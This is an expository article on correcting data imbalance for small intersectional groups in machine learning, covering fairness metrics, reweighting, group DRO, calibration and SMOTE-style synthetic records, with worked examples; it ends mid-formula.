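# Correcting data imbalance for very small intersectional groups, and the ethical limits on synthetic data such as generated faces

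## Small intersectional groups and why models fail on them

A machine-learning model predicts an outcome, such as whether a person will repay a loan or has a disease, from patterns in the records of people whose outcomes its developers already know. Data imbalance occurs when some kinds of people have far fewer records than others. It tends to be worst for people who belong to several minorities at once. A dataset with thousands of women may include only a few dozen Black women over 65. People who share a particular combination of identities form an intersectional group, or subgroup. Developers can try to make up for a group's small size by giving its records more weight, repeating them, generating new ones, or drawing on related groups. Generating records also raises ethical objections, especially when the records are pictures of faces, and critics raise some of these objections even when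 the technique improves accuracy.

### Intersectionality in law and in computer science

The idea of intersectionality comes from American employment law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examines how courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In DeGraffenreid v General Motors, five Black women sued over a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in seniority-based layoffs. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women for years, although those women were white. It recommended joining the race claim to another lawsuit. It would not hear a claim on behalf of Black women as such because it feared that protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would open Pandora's box.

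The difficulty in Moore v Hughes Helicopters was partly one of small numbers. Over the three years at issue, Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts and white men at least 70%. The court refused to let Moore represent all women because she had complained only as a Black woman, so she could not use the company's overall figures on women or its figures on race. Crenshaw points out that a plaintiff in this position may find too few Black women on the payroll for a statistically significant sample, and auditors of machine-learning models now face much the same problem.

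Crenshaw, however, was concerned less with sample size than with the different ways Black women experience discrimination. She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several at once, can cause an injury. Black women may face the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, or both together. Sometimes they face discrimination "as Black women", which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

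*Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduce intersectionality to optimizing fairness scores over subgroups. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, objects that this approach considers intersecting attributes (race, gender) but neglects intersecting oppression (racism, sexism). For example, a count by subgroup will show that a face dataset has few Black women, but not whether the workers who gathered the images took white and male faces as typical, or whether the engineering team had anyone likely to notice.

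Error rates for each subgroup can show that a model fails Black women without showing what kind of discrimination is behind the failure. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white men, 60% of white women and 55% of Black men. If the two disadvantages added up, it would approve 45% of Black women. If it approves only 25%, the other 20 points come from the combination of race and gender (25 − 55 − 60 + 70 = −20). Kanubala and Valera use this interaction term to define intersectional discrimination in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*. They built artificial loan data in which they could switch each kind of bias on or off, and found that the usual "intersectional" fairness measures responded far more strongly to additive bias than to the interaction alone.

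### How fast groups shrink

Each added attribute divides the same people into smaller groups. Two sexes, six racial groups, five age bands and two disability statuses give 2 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 120 groups. An even split of 10,000 people would put about 83 in each group, but real populations are not evenly split. If the rarest values of the four attributes have shares of 0.5, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, and the attributes are independent, the share of people with all four is 0.00005. A dataset of 10,000 people would then contain an average of 0.5 people from that group, and about six in ten such datasets would contain none. Real attributes are correlated. Disability is more common in old age, for example, so the true number could be higher, but even a fourfold increase would bring the average to only two people.

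Combining *n* two-valued attributes produces 2ⁿ groups (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, 2024). A fairly modest European list of three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produces 2,592 groups, even without age. Benchmark datasets also have few people in each group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports one version of Adult Income, a standard dataset drawn from US census records, with 4,522 people for training and 228 groups. The average group has 19.9 members, of whom 4.9 have the positive outcome. For a larger Taiwanese credit dataset, with 15,000 people and 285 groups, the averages are 52.6 and 11.6.

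Kong sees a dilemma in deciding how finely to divide groups. Either one keeps dividing until each group is a single individual, or one chooses, more or less arbitrarily, which combinations deserve protection. Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, answer that intersectionality should guide inquiry and need not serve as a theory of categories. That may settle the philosophical regress, but a developer still has to decide which columns to include in the dataset.

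### Few chairs and few wooden chairs

Machine learning has long dealt with rare things, but mostly with rare labels. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, distinguish this from the intersectional case with an example from image recognition. A dataset may contain too few chairs, or it may contain plenty of chairs but only a few wooden ones, which look different from the others. A small intersectional group is like the wooden chairs, a rare kind within a label that may be common.

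In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 people, 3,000 have the positive outcome (say, they would repay a loan), so the positive label is not rare. One intersectional group has 40 members, 8 positive and 32 negative. Each set of people who share both a group and an outcome label is called a cell, so this group has two cells. A developer concerned only with the label might count each positive record 7/3 times to balance positives and negatives. The group's 8 positives would still make up 0.27% of all positives.

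Training usually selects the version of the model with the lowest average error over everyone. The 40 contribute 0.4% of that average and the 8 contribute 0.08%. If the model finds 80% of the other 2,992 positives, it finds 79.8% of all positives when it misses all 8 and 80.1% when it finds all 8, a difference of less than a third of a percentage point.

This need not hurt anyone if the same features predict the outcome for the 40 as for the rest, because a model that learns from the majority will then serve the minority too. Wang and colleagues found some census tasks where this was true and others where the patterns differed. The harm comes when the patterns differ. Perhaps a long gap in employment signals default for most applicants, but members of this group often leave work to care for relatives and repay as reliably as anyone. A simple model has one setting for employment gaps, and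 the other 9,960 people determine it. A more flexible model can keep a separate setting for the group, but it has only 8 positives and 32 negatives to estimate it from. If 5 of the 8 happen to live in one district, the model may treat the district as a sign of creditworthiness. This is overfitting, where a model reproduces accidents of the sample that will not recur in new people.

### Measuring the failure

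The true positive rate is the share of people who truly have the positive outcome whom the model identifies correctly. The Equal Opportunity gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates:

Equal Opportunity gap = P(predicted positive | truly positive, group A) − P(predicted positive | truly positive, group B)

Group B is often everyone outside group A. The measure suits decisions in which a positive prediction brings a benefit, because each missed positive is a person who qualified for the benefit and did not get it. With many groups, Wang and colleagues follow earlier work and take the largest difference between any two, though they also show that this ignores the rates of the groups in between. For example, true positive rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 give a score of 0.7, and so do rates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8.

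In the group of 40, only the 8 positives count toward the true positive rate. If the model finds 6 of them, the rate is 75%, and finding one more or one fewer would change it by 12.5 points. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works tolerably well in small samples, runs from about 41% to 93%. For the same rate among all 3,000 positives, the interval would be roughly 73% to 77%. The calculation for the small group also assumes that all 8 positives are available for testing, but a developer who sets aside 30% of the data for testing will have two or three.

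Simpler formulas understate the uncertainty in groups this small. For a result of 8 out of 8, the textbook confidence interval runs from 100% to 100% because the estimated variance is zero, whereas Wilson's runs from 68% to 100%. The toolbox *meval* (2025) switches to a different interval for one common performance score in groups of 50 or fewer, because the usual method covers the true value poorly at that size.

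With only 8 positives in a group, an auditor can easily miss a large failure. If a model finds 80% of positives outside the group, a one-sided test at the 5% level will flag a lower rate inside it only when the model misses at least 5 of the 8. If the group's real rate were 50%, a gap of 30 points, the test would overlook the difference nearly two times in three. An auditor can just as easily find a large gap where no real difference exists. If a model had a real rate of 80% in each of 120 groups with 8 positives apiece, the largest observed gap between two groups would still be 62.5 points or more about seven times in ten, from chance alone.

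Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this a resolution limit. They work mainly with a different measure, the share of each group that receives a positive prediction, which uses every member of the group. Even so, when 90% of the population receives a negative prediction, a test cannot establish that a group of fewer than 35 people is disadvantaged, even if every member receives a negative prediction. They also compared their test with the common practice of flagging any difference above a fixed threshold. Across 20 random divisions of a criminal-justice dataset, the threshold flagged one small group in roughly half and cleared it in the others.

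Acting on such noise can make a model's predictions worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tested a credit model on a dataset where hardly any gap was distinguishable from chance. A penalty on unfairness that ignored statistical significance raised the model's prediction error (log loss) from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same score as predicting a 50% chance for everyone. Penalizing only significant gaps avoided the damage, but a real disparity in a small group can fail to reach significance, and then the method does little to correct it.

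Another response is to weight each group's disparity by the group's size, as Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018. Himmelreich and colleagues show that if the weighted disparity must stay below 0.01, any group under 1% of the population has essentially no protection. The 40 make up 0.4%, so the model could be wrong about every one of them and right about everybody else and still pass. Worse, collecting more data from the group raises its weight and can make a passing model fail. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, raise the same worry about small groups' lack of protection.

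Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to ask who bears the burden of proof. An optimist presumes the model is adequate until the data show otherwise, while a pessimist presumes it is inadequate until the data show that it is adequate. If the required true positive rate is 70%, a model that correctly identifies 6 out of 8 positives is acceptable to the optimist but not to the pessimist. The data can't be used to decide which presumption is right, and the choice should arguably depend on how much a missed positive harms the person.

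### Fine labels for testing, and not always for training

Tests on large groups are less noisy, but they can miss disparities at the intersections of those groups. Kong repeats an example from Kearns and colleagues of a classifier that gives the positive result only to Black men and white women. It treats the races equally and the sexes equally, but it rejects every Black woman. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial software that classified faces by gender found error rates of 20.8 to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) likewise warn in *FairSelect* that assessing one attribute at a time may understate disparities in clinical models.

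Wang and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating at the finest level the data allow, with error bars, and reporting results for the larger group alongside. This seems right, because an interval from 41% to 93% accurately reflects how little is known about the group of 40, whereas a narrow interval for a broader group describes a different population.

In training, however, the finest racial labels do not always produce the smallest disparities, as their study of Asian Pacific Islanders in Californian census data shows. They trained a baseline model and five fairness algorithms on two tasks, predicting income and predicting whether a person's commute exceeds 20 minutes. They used the same records with three versions of the racial labels: one aggregate group, two groups (Asian; Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander), or more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. In every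 case they measured the largest difference in true positive rates between the finest groups. The lowest value of this measure on the commuting task, 0.03 ± 0.01, came from an algorithm that had only the two-group labels.

Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because models overfit when groups are small, or because some groups are similar enough to benefit from common treatment. They expect less of a problem with methods that adjust a finished model, since these typically estimate only one or two numbers per group, such as a cut-off score. A companion test on people who gave their race as "Other" also had mixed results. On the income task, two algorithms did better when each of these people was given the racial label of the most similar record. Wang and colleagues urge extreme caution about recategorizing people, even when it improves accuracy.

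The Asian Pacific Islander study kept only groups with at least 300 people, 30 positives and 30 negatives, so it would have excluded a group of 40 with 8 positives before training. Overfitting should be a greater danger at that size, which makes it even harder to assume that a separate label will help, but the experiment does not measure how much greater the danger is.

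## Reweighting and repeating the people already in the data

The simplest ways to correct for a group's small size keep its members' records unchanged and adjust only how much each record counts. Training usually adds up a model's errors over all the records and adjusts the model to make the total as small as possible. Reweighting multiplies each record's error by a weight before the addition, so a mistake on a record with a weight of 2 counts as much as two mistakes on records with a weight of 1.

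### Weights that break the link between group and outcome

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques*, proposed a formula that many fairness toolkits still use. It gives every record in a cell the same weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records the cell would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. In the hypothetical dataset of 10,000 people, 30% are positive, and the intersectional group has 40 members. If group and label were unrelated, the group would have 12 positives and 28 negatives. It actually has 8 and 32, so each positive gets a weight of 12/8 = 1.5 and each negative gets 28/32 = 0.875. Positives now carry 30% of the group's weight, as in the whole dataset. Everyone else's weight stays within 0.2% of 1.

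The weighted counts of 12 positives and 28 negatives still add up to 40, so the group has 0.4% of the total weight before and after. The formula removes the link between group and label but doesn't make up for the group's small size. If the group had started with 12 positives, every weight would be 1 and the method would do nothing. Kamiran and Calders wanted training data in which each group had the same rate of positive outcomes, and were not trying to help small groups in particular.

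Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, work out what these weights do to a logistic regression, a model that adds up a score from a person's features and converts it into a probability. If group membership is one of the features, the weights add a constant to the log-odds of everyone in the group:

shift = logit P(positive) − logit P(positive | group), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

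This holds exactly only in large samples and when the model has the right form. For the 40, the shift is −0.85 + 1.39 = 0.54, which multiplies each member's odds of repayment by about 1.7. An estimated chance of repayment of 20% becomes 30%, and 45% becomes 58%. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender would approve more members of the group, and the true positive rate should rise. But the members' ranking stays the same, and if the model wrongly treats their employment gaps as a sign of default, it will go on doing so. The lender could get the same result by leaving the weights alone and lowering the group's cut-off to about 37%.

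Reweighting shifts a group with more positives than average the other way. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets in which a minority, a fifth of the population, had a condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%). Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have called this a success. When the minority had the condition less often than the majority, reweighting lowered its miss rate by 11.2 points.

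The smaller group bears most of the change because the overall rate depends mainly on the larger one. This should apply even more to a group of 40, although the simulations did not include intersectional groups. They also assumed accurate labels. If doctors screen some women less often for postpartum depression, the records will understate how many of them have it, and raising their predicted risk may correct an error.

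Results on real patients have been less consistent. Souligne and colleagues predicted strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat and compared subgroups defined by race and gender. They tried fairness techniques one at a time on seven types of model. Only 22.3% of these runs reduced the gap in equalized odds, which covers both true and false positive rates, and on average the gap grew. Reweighting substantially narrowed the gap for one type, the support vector machine, with almost no loss of accuracy.

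### Giving the group as much weight as everyone else

A developer can compensate for the group's small size by giving its 40 members the same total weight as the other 9,960 people combined. If the weights still add up to 10,000, each of the 40 has a weight of 125 and everyone else has a weight of about 0.5. A mistake on one member of the group then counts as much as the same mistake on 249 people outside it.

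The price of such unequal weights is a loss of precision, which statisticians summarize as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average of about the same precision. With equal weights it is 10,000. With weights of 125 and 0.502 it is 10,000² / (40 × 125² + 9,960 × 0.502²), or about 159. When two groups share the weight equally, it cannot exceed four times the size of the smaller group, however large the other group is. If the developer balances all four cells, each of the 8 positives has a weight of 312.5 and the effective sample size falls to about 102.

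The loss matters most where the group and everyone else share a setting. In a simple model with one setting for employment gaps, the other 9,960 records almost entirely determined that setting before reweighting. After it, the group's 40 records have as much influence as the other 9,960 combined, which may be what the group needs. But the setting will vary from one sample to the next roughly as if the developer had collected 159 records, and that imprecision affects every applicant. A model with entirely separate settings for the group generally gains nothing from reweighting, because giving all 40 records the same weight does not change which settings fit them best.

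Repeating a record has the same effect as weighting it. If a model's error on a record is *e*, 125 copies add 125*e* to the total, as would a weight of 125. In expectation, so would adding records from an ideal generator. Kamiran and Calders suggested resampling for software that cannot handle weights. The developer draws records at random with replacement from each cell until the cell reaches the size it would have if group and label were unrelated. For the group of 40, that means 12 draws from the 8 positives and 28 from the 32 negatives. On average, 12 draws miss 1.6 of the 8 positives, a serious loss for a group this small. It is safer to keep all 8 and draw only the 4 extra at random. The developer should also set aside the test data before copying anything. Otherwise, copies of the same person's record will end up in both the training and the test data, and the test score will be inflated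 because the model was trained on some of the people it is tested on.

Neither weights nor copies add information about the group, and both magnify errors and coincidences in its records. Suppose a clerk has entered one of the group's defaulters as having repaid. Without weights, this is one error in 10,000 records. With a weight of 125, it has as much influence as 249 wrong entries outside the group. Similarly, five of the group's positives who happen to live in one district count as much as 1,245 applicants outside the group.

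### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

Large neural networks often have enough adjustable parameters to classify every training record correctly. Weights may then make little difference to the finished model, because a weight multiplies a record's error, and an error near zero stays small even when multiplied by 125.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. The weights strongly affected early predictions, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images classified as dogs. Networks trained with different weights agreed with one another about as much as networks trained with the same weights from different random starting points.

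Byrd and Lipton draw on an explanation from simpler, linear models. Once such a model separates the two classes, further training moves the boundary toward the position with the widest margin between them. That position depends on where the records lie, not on how many times each is repeated, so oversampling by repetition has the same weakness as weighting. Byrd and Lipton restored some of weighting's effect with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameter values and makes a perfect fit harder to reach.

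Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early benefit. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 examples of each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40 and the two rare ones by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In a simplified mathematical version, where common classes have *R* times as many examples as rare ones, the time between learning the first distinction and the last is √*R* − 1 times the time taken to learn the first. With suitable weights, it is at most 0.41 times that, whatever the value of *R*. Training with and without weights eventually reaches the same result, so the weights help only if the developer stops before then. The experiment used rare labels rather than rare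 groups within a label, but the argument about a perfect fit applies to both.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, combined regularization with a different goal for training. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, looks for the model whose worst group does best:

minimize, over models, the maximum over groups of the group's average error

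The procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it after every step in which the group's error is high, so the developer does not have to guess the right weights in advance.

Group DRO alone did not help when the model fit the training data perfectly. When the task was to recognize hair color in celebrity photographs, where the rarest group was blond men, it reached 100% accuracy on every group in training but 41.1% on the worst group in testing, the same as ordinary training. With a much stronger L2 penalty, its worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training with a strong penalty reached only 37.8%. The penalty keeps the model from fitting every training record, and group DRO keeps the remaining errors from all falling on the rare group.

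In another of their tasks, the smallest group was about the size of the group of 40, with 56 photographs of waterbirds on land out of 4,795. Even with the penalty, accuracy in this group was 15.4 points lower on new images than in training, while in the largest group it was 1 point lower. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's error, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant that the developer tunes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Fixed weights based on group size came fairly close to group DRO on both image tasks, but on a language task they did worse than no weights, apparently because they overemphasized the rare group.

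Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that simple reweighting, or discarding records from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, matched the best methods of the time. Discarding is hardly an option here, because equalizing the four cells would leave 8 people in each, or 32 of the original 10,000. They also found that knowing people's groups matters most when choosing between models, such as when deciding how strong a penalty to use or when to stop training. This is difficult for the group of 40, because a developer would have to choose between dozens of settings using its two or three test positives.

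Later work has mostly confirmed the need for regularization. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied a method related to group DRO to a language model with 3 billion parameters. A stronger penalty narrowed the range of the groups' errors on new data from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO needs a group label for every training record, so developers must collect everyone's race, age and disability status. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) reports that dividing the data too finely fragments the training and prevents it from working, which is a risk when running group DRO on 120 intersectional groups. Another approach is to train a network normally and then retrain only its last layer with weights. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this approach when there are about as many records as parameters to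 adjust, so the choice of weights still matters.

Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, tested group DRO on a cell even smaller than the 8 positives. Of their 734 lung scans for training, 5 showed squamous cell carcinoma in a woman. For this cell, the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.25 with a conventional weighted loss and 0.53 with plain group DRO. They then added a term meant to keep the groups' weights from differing too much. As they increased its strength, the F1 score was 0.33, then 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32.

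They recommend the setting that scored 0.64, but that result is probably luck. In their equations, the extra term affects neither the update of the group weights nor the gradient that trains the network, so changing its strength should not change what the network learns. If the code follows the equations, the spread from 0.32 to 0.64 shows how much the score for such a small cell varies by chance, which makes the advantage of group DRO over conventional weights uncertain too.

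The same experiments included a second task, detecting COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals. Every method scored near zero on COVID cases from one hospital. Johnny and colleagues suspect an unfamiliar scanner and conclude that reweighting cannot make up for it. However, their validation data had no COVID cases from that hospital, so no model could have found any, and the low scores may not reflect a failure of the methods.

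### Distorted risk estimates

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual outcomes. For example, about 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% chance of being positive turn out to be positive. Calibration matters whenever someone uses the probability itself, as when a doctor explains a risk to a patient or a bank sets an interest rate. Weighting positives and negatives differently distorts these probabilities. If a developer counts each positive 7/3 times to balance the labels in the dataset of 10,000, a person whose real chance is 30% will get an estimate of about 50%.

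Ruben van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed in 2022 that the usual corrections for rare outcomes, including repeating records, made clinical prediction models greatly overestimate risk without ranking patients any better. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) likewise reports that weighting raised the predicted probabilities of most positive cases in simulated data with 13% positives.

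Recalibration can repair much of this without changing how people are ranked. If the developer knows how much the weights multiplied the odds, dividing the predicted odds by the same number restores the estimates. Otherwise, the developer can compare predictions with outcomes in unweighted data and fit a correction, which often just multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.

This is harder for a small group. Kamiran and Calders's weights raise the average estimate in the group of 40 from 20% to 30%, but this moves the average over all 10,000 people by only 0.04 percentage points, so an overall check would not reveal it. A check within the group could not rule out 30% as the correct rate, because with 8 positives among 40 people, the 95% Wilson interval for the real rate runs from about 10% to 35%.

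Recalibrating each group separately also undoes the shift that raised the group's true positive rate. A lender who wants accurate risks and fewer missed positives would do better to keep the calibrated estimates and openly lower the group's cut-off. Ionescu and colleagues also suggest separate cut-offs when the aim is to equalize error rates. The problem does not arise in the same way when all 40 members get a weight of 125. Positives and negatives in the group then count equally, so a logistic regression that includes group membership will still match the group's average rate.

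### Who decides how much a record counts

Some objections to weights are ethical and would remain even if the weights worked perfectly. Wang and colleagues worry about weights that a system learns during training, because the model's parameters then determine which individuals are "over- or under-valued". A developer using Kamiran and Calders's formula can explain before training why a record counts 1.5 times, but one using group DRO can only report the weights afterward. In the version that Johnny and colleagues used, each update multiplies a group's weight by e^(0.01 × error) and then rescales all the weights. If one group's error stayed 0.5 above another's for 500 updates, its weight relative to the other group's would grow about 12-fold. This would happen whether the error was high because training had neglected the group or because the group's labels were wrong.

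Minor programming choices can matter as much. Johnny and colleagues' network processed 8 scans at a time, and a group with no scan in a batch was counted as having zero error, which lowered its weight relative to the others. If the batches were random, the rarest group, with 5 scans, was missing from about 95% of them. So a method meant to protect that group lowered its weight most of the time, probably unintentionally.

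This objection seems to apply more to unexamined weights than to weighting itself. A weight sets how much an error on one record counts during training, not how much the person is worth. Developers can limit, record and publish learned weights, and they remain responsible for the rule that produces them, even if they never choose any individual weight.

The other objection is to weighting each group's disparity by its size. Himmelreich and colleagues raise it, and Wang and colleagues make it against two intersectional training methods. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of combining the unfairness that different groups experience and note that researchers have not agreed on one. Suppose the true positive rate is 30 points too low in the group of 40 and 3 points too low in a group of 2,000. An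 average weighted by population gives 3.5 points, an average that counts each group equally gives 16.5, and the maximum is 30. A developer who used the population average could almost ignore the group of 40, while one who used the maximum would be relying on a rate calculated from 8 people.

Defenders of reweighting can reply that counting every record once is also a choice. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes this point about medical data, with patients grouped by the combination of tests they had. Ordinary training weights each group by how often doctors happened to order that combination when the data were collected. Similarly, a lender that rarely advertised to older Black women will have few of their records, and if every record has equal weight, that past advertising affects how much these women count in training.

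The reply is right that leaving the weights alone needs a justification, but it does not show that 125 is the right weight. There is a serious argument for counting each person once, since every applicant has the same interest in a correct decision, and weighting groups equally makes a mistake about one person count 249 times as much as the same mistake about another. The case for equal group weights is strongest when the group is small because of how the data was collected, or when mistakes do more harm to its members. It is weaker when the model already serves the group well, because the weights then make everyone's predictions less precise and help the group little.

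## Making new records for a small group

Increasing the weights of the group's 8 positives doesn't add any new examples. A developer can instead add records of people who do not exist, hoping that a model trained on many slightly different positives will do better on new people than one trained on the same 8 counted hundreds of times.

### Interpolating between two people

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed what is still the standard way of doing this. SMOTE is short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique. They designed it for rare labels, but a developer can apply it within a single cell, such as the group's 8 positives:

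1. Choose a record x from the cell.
2. Find its nearest neighbors in the same cell, usually five, and pick one of them at random.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Make a new record with the same group and label: x_new = x + λ(x_neighbor − x).

Suppose one of the 8 earns $30,000 and has an employment gap of 14 months, while a neighbor earns $38,000 and has a gap of 6 months. If λ is 0.25, the new record has an income of 30,000 + 0.25 × 8,000 = $32,000 and a gap of 14 − 0.25 × 8 = 12 months. The units affect who counts as a neighbor, because a difference of 8,000 dollars far outweighs a difference of 8 months when distance is calculated. Developers therefore usually put all features on a common scale first.

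Because both features use the same λ, the new record lies on the straight line between the two people. Chawla and colleagues also describe a point on the line in their text, but their pseudo-code draws a new random number for each feature. If those numbers were 0.25 for income and 0.75 for the gap, the new record would have an income of $32,000 and a gap of 8 months, which is off the line but still between the two people on each feature.

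Eight people form 28 pairs, and with five neighbors each, SMOTE places new records on 20 to 28 of the lines connecting them. The largest cell in the dataset of 10,000 is the 6,968 negatives outside the group. To match it, SMOTE would place 6,960 new positives on those lines. None of them could have a higher income than the best-paid of the 8 or a longer gap than the longest in the group. The new records would also cluster toward the middle. If each person's partner were chosen at random from the other seven, the variance of the new records would be about 62% of the variance among the 8.

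SMOTE creates new records between existing positives and labels them positive too. If some of the group's 32 negatives have similar incomes and gaps, many of the new records will describe people who would probably default but will be labeled as repaid.

Categories cause a different problem, since there is no value a quarter of the way between two districts. For data that mixes numbers and categories, Chawla and colleagues fill in each category with its most common value among the neighbors. Suppose, as before, that 5 of the 8 people happen to live in one district, and the other three each live in a different one. Whoever SMOTE starts from, at least two of the five neighbors live in the popular district, and no other district has more than one. Every new record therefore gets the popular district. Copying would have kept that district's share at 63%, but SMOTE raises it to nearly 100%, which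 makes a coincidence look like a real pattern in the group.

ADASYN, or adaptive synthetic sampling, also interpolates, but it makes more records from the positives that are hardest to recognize. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) describes how it finds each positive's nearest neighbors among all the training records, works out what share of them are negative, and divides up the new records in proportion to that share. But a mislabeled record can look much like a positive that is hard to recognize. Suppose one of eight positives is a defaulter whom a clerk entered as having repaid. All five of that person's nearest neighbors are negative, while each of the other seven positives has two negative neighbors out of five. ADASYN will make 26% of the new records from the wrong entry, compared with 12.5% for SMOTE.

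### What SMOTE achieves with rare labels

Chawla and colleagues used decision trees, which divide people into boxes by their features, to explain why SMOTE works better than copying records. Copies tend to produce a tight box around each repeated record, whereas interpolated records tend to produce larger boxes that a new positive is more likely to fall into. On mammography data with 260 positives, trees trained with SMOTE were smaller than those trained with many copies and identified more positives.

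Their smallest set of positives, about the size of the group of 40, was 41 oil slicks in satellite data, against 896 look-alikes. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive higher than a random negative. It was 0.852 when they only discarded negatives. When they also added SMOTE records, it ranged from 0.816 to 0.854 depending on how many they added, so SMOTE hardly improved the AUC at best and clearly lowered it at worst.

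Later evidence suggests that SMOTE often does little more than move the cut-off. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with no resampling in 636 combinations of dataset and model. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of the comparisons on the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates, which depends on the cut-off, but in only 49.7% on AUC, which does not. It worsened the Brier score, which penalizes inaccurate probabilities, in 470 of the 636. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong types of model, adjusting the cut-off without adding records gave a higher geometric mean than SMOTE, and class weights did about as well as SMOTE. SMOTE also lowered the AUC of a recent model, pretrained on millions of artificial datasets, by a median of 0.017.

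Some evidence is favorable. In a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács on 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. Intharah and colleagues note that this benchmark did not include strong ensemble models, class weights or tuned cut-offs. All these studies concern rare labels, so they do not show how SMOTE affects a rare group within a common label. They do show that a developer should compare SMOTE with a change of cut-off before crediting the new records with an improvement.

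Results in applied papers need particular caution. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before setting aside the test data. The model then trains on records that SMOTE made partly from people in the test data. This overlap is easier to overlook than the overlap caused by copying records, because a search for duplicates will not find the synthetic ones.

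### Generators that learn the pattern

A learned generator estimates the overall pattern in the data and draws new records from it, so a new record need not lie between two existing ones. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model adds random noise to real records and trains a network to predict that noise. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a plausible record remains.

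One generator can serve several cells if the developer specifies which cell to produce. It then learns most of its parameters from the whole dataset and uses the 8 positives only to learn how their cell differs. This is an advantage over interpolation if the group resembles other people in most respects. If it does not, the generator may give the group's new records the majority's patterns, or produce combinations of attributes that no real person has.

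There is little independent evidence on these generators. Intharah and colleagues found 561 papers proposing a generator for imbalanced data, 418 of them since 2023, but only one independent comparison with SMOTE-type methods. That comparison tested ten strategies on 13 datasets. On most datasets, leaving the imbalance uncorrected was competitive when the model was strong.

### When balancing narrows the gap

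In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) work out when new records should reduce the Equal Opportunity gap. They consider two groups, A and B, and two labels, which make four cells. The model uses people's features but not their group, and applies the same rule to everyone. They identify two ways imbalance can disadvantage group B.

Prevalence imbalance means that a smaller share of B than of A is positive. Suppose the developer adds ideal records of B's positives until the shares match. The predicted log-odds for a person with features x then rise by

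shift(x) = ln(1 + (OR − 1) × ω(x))

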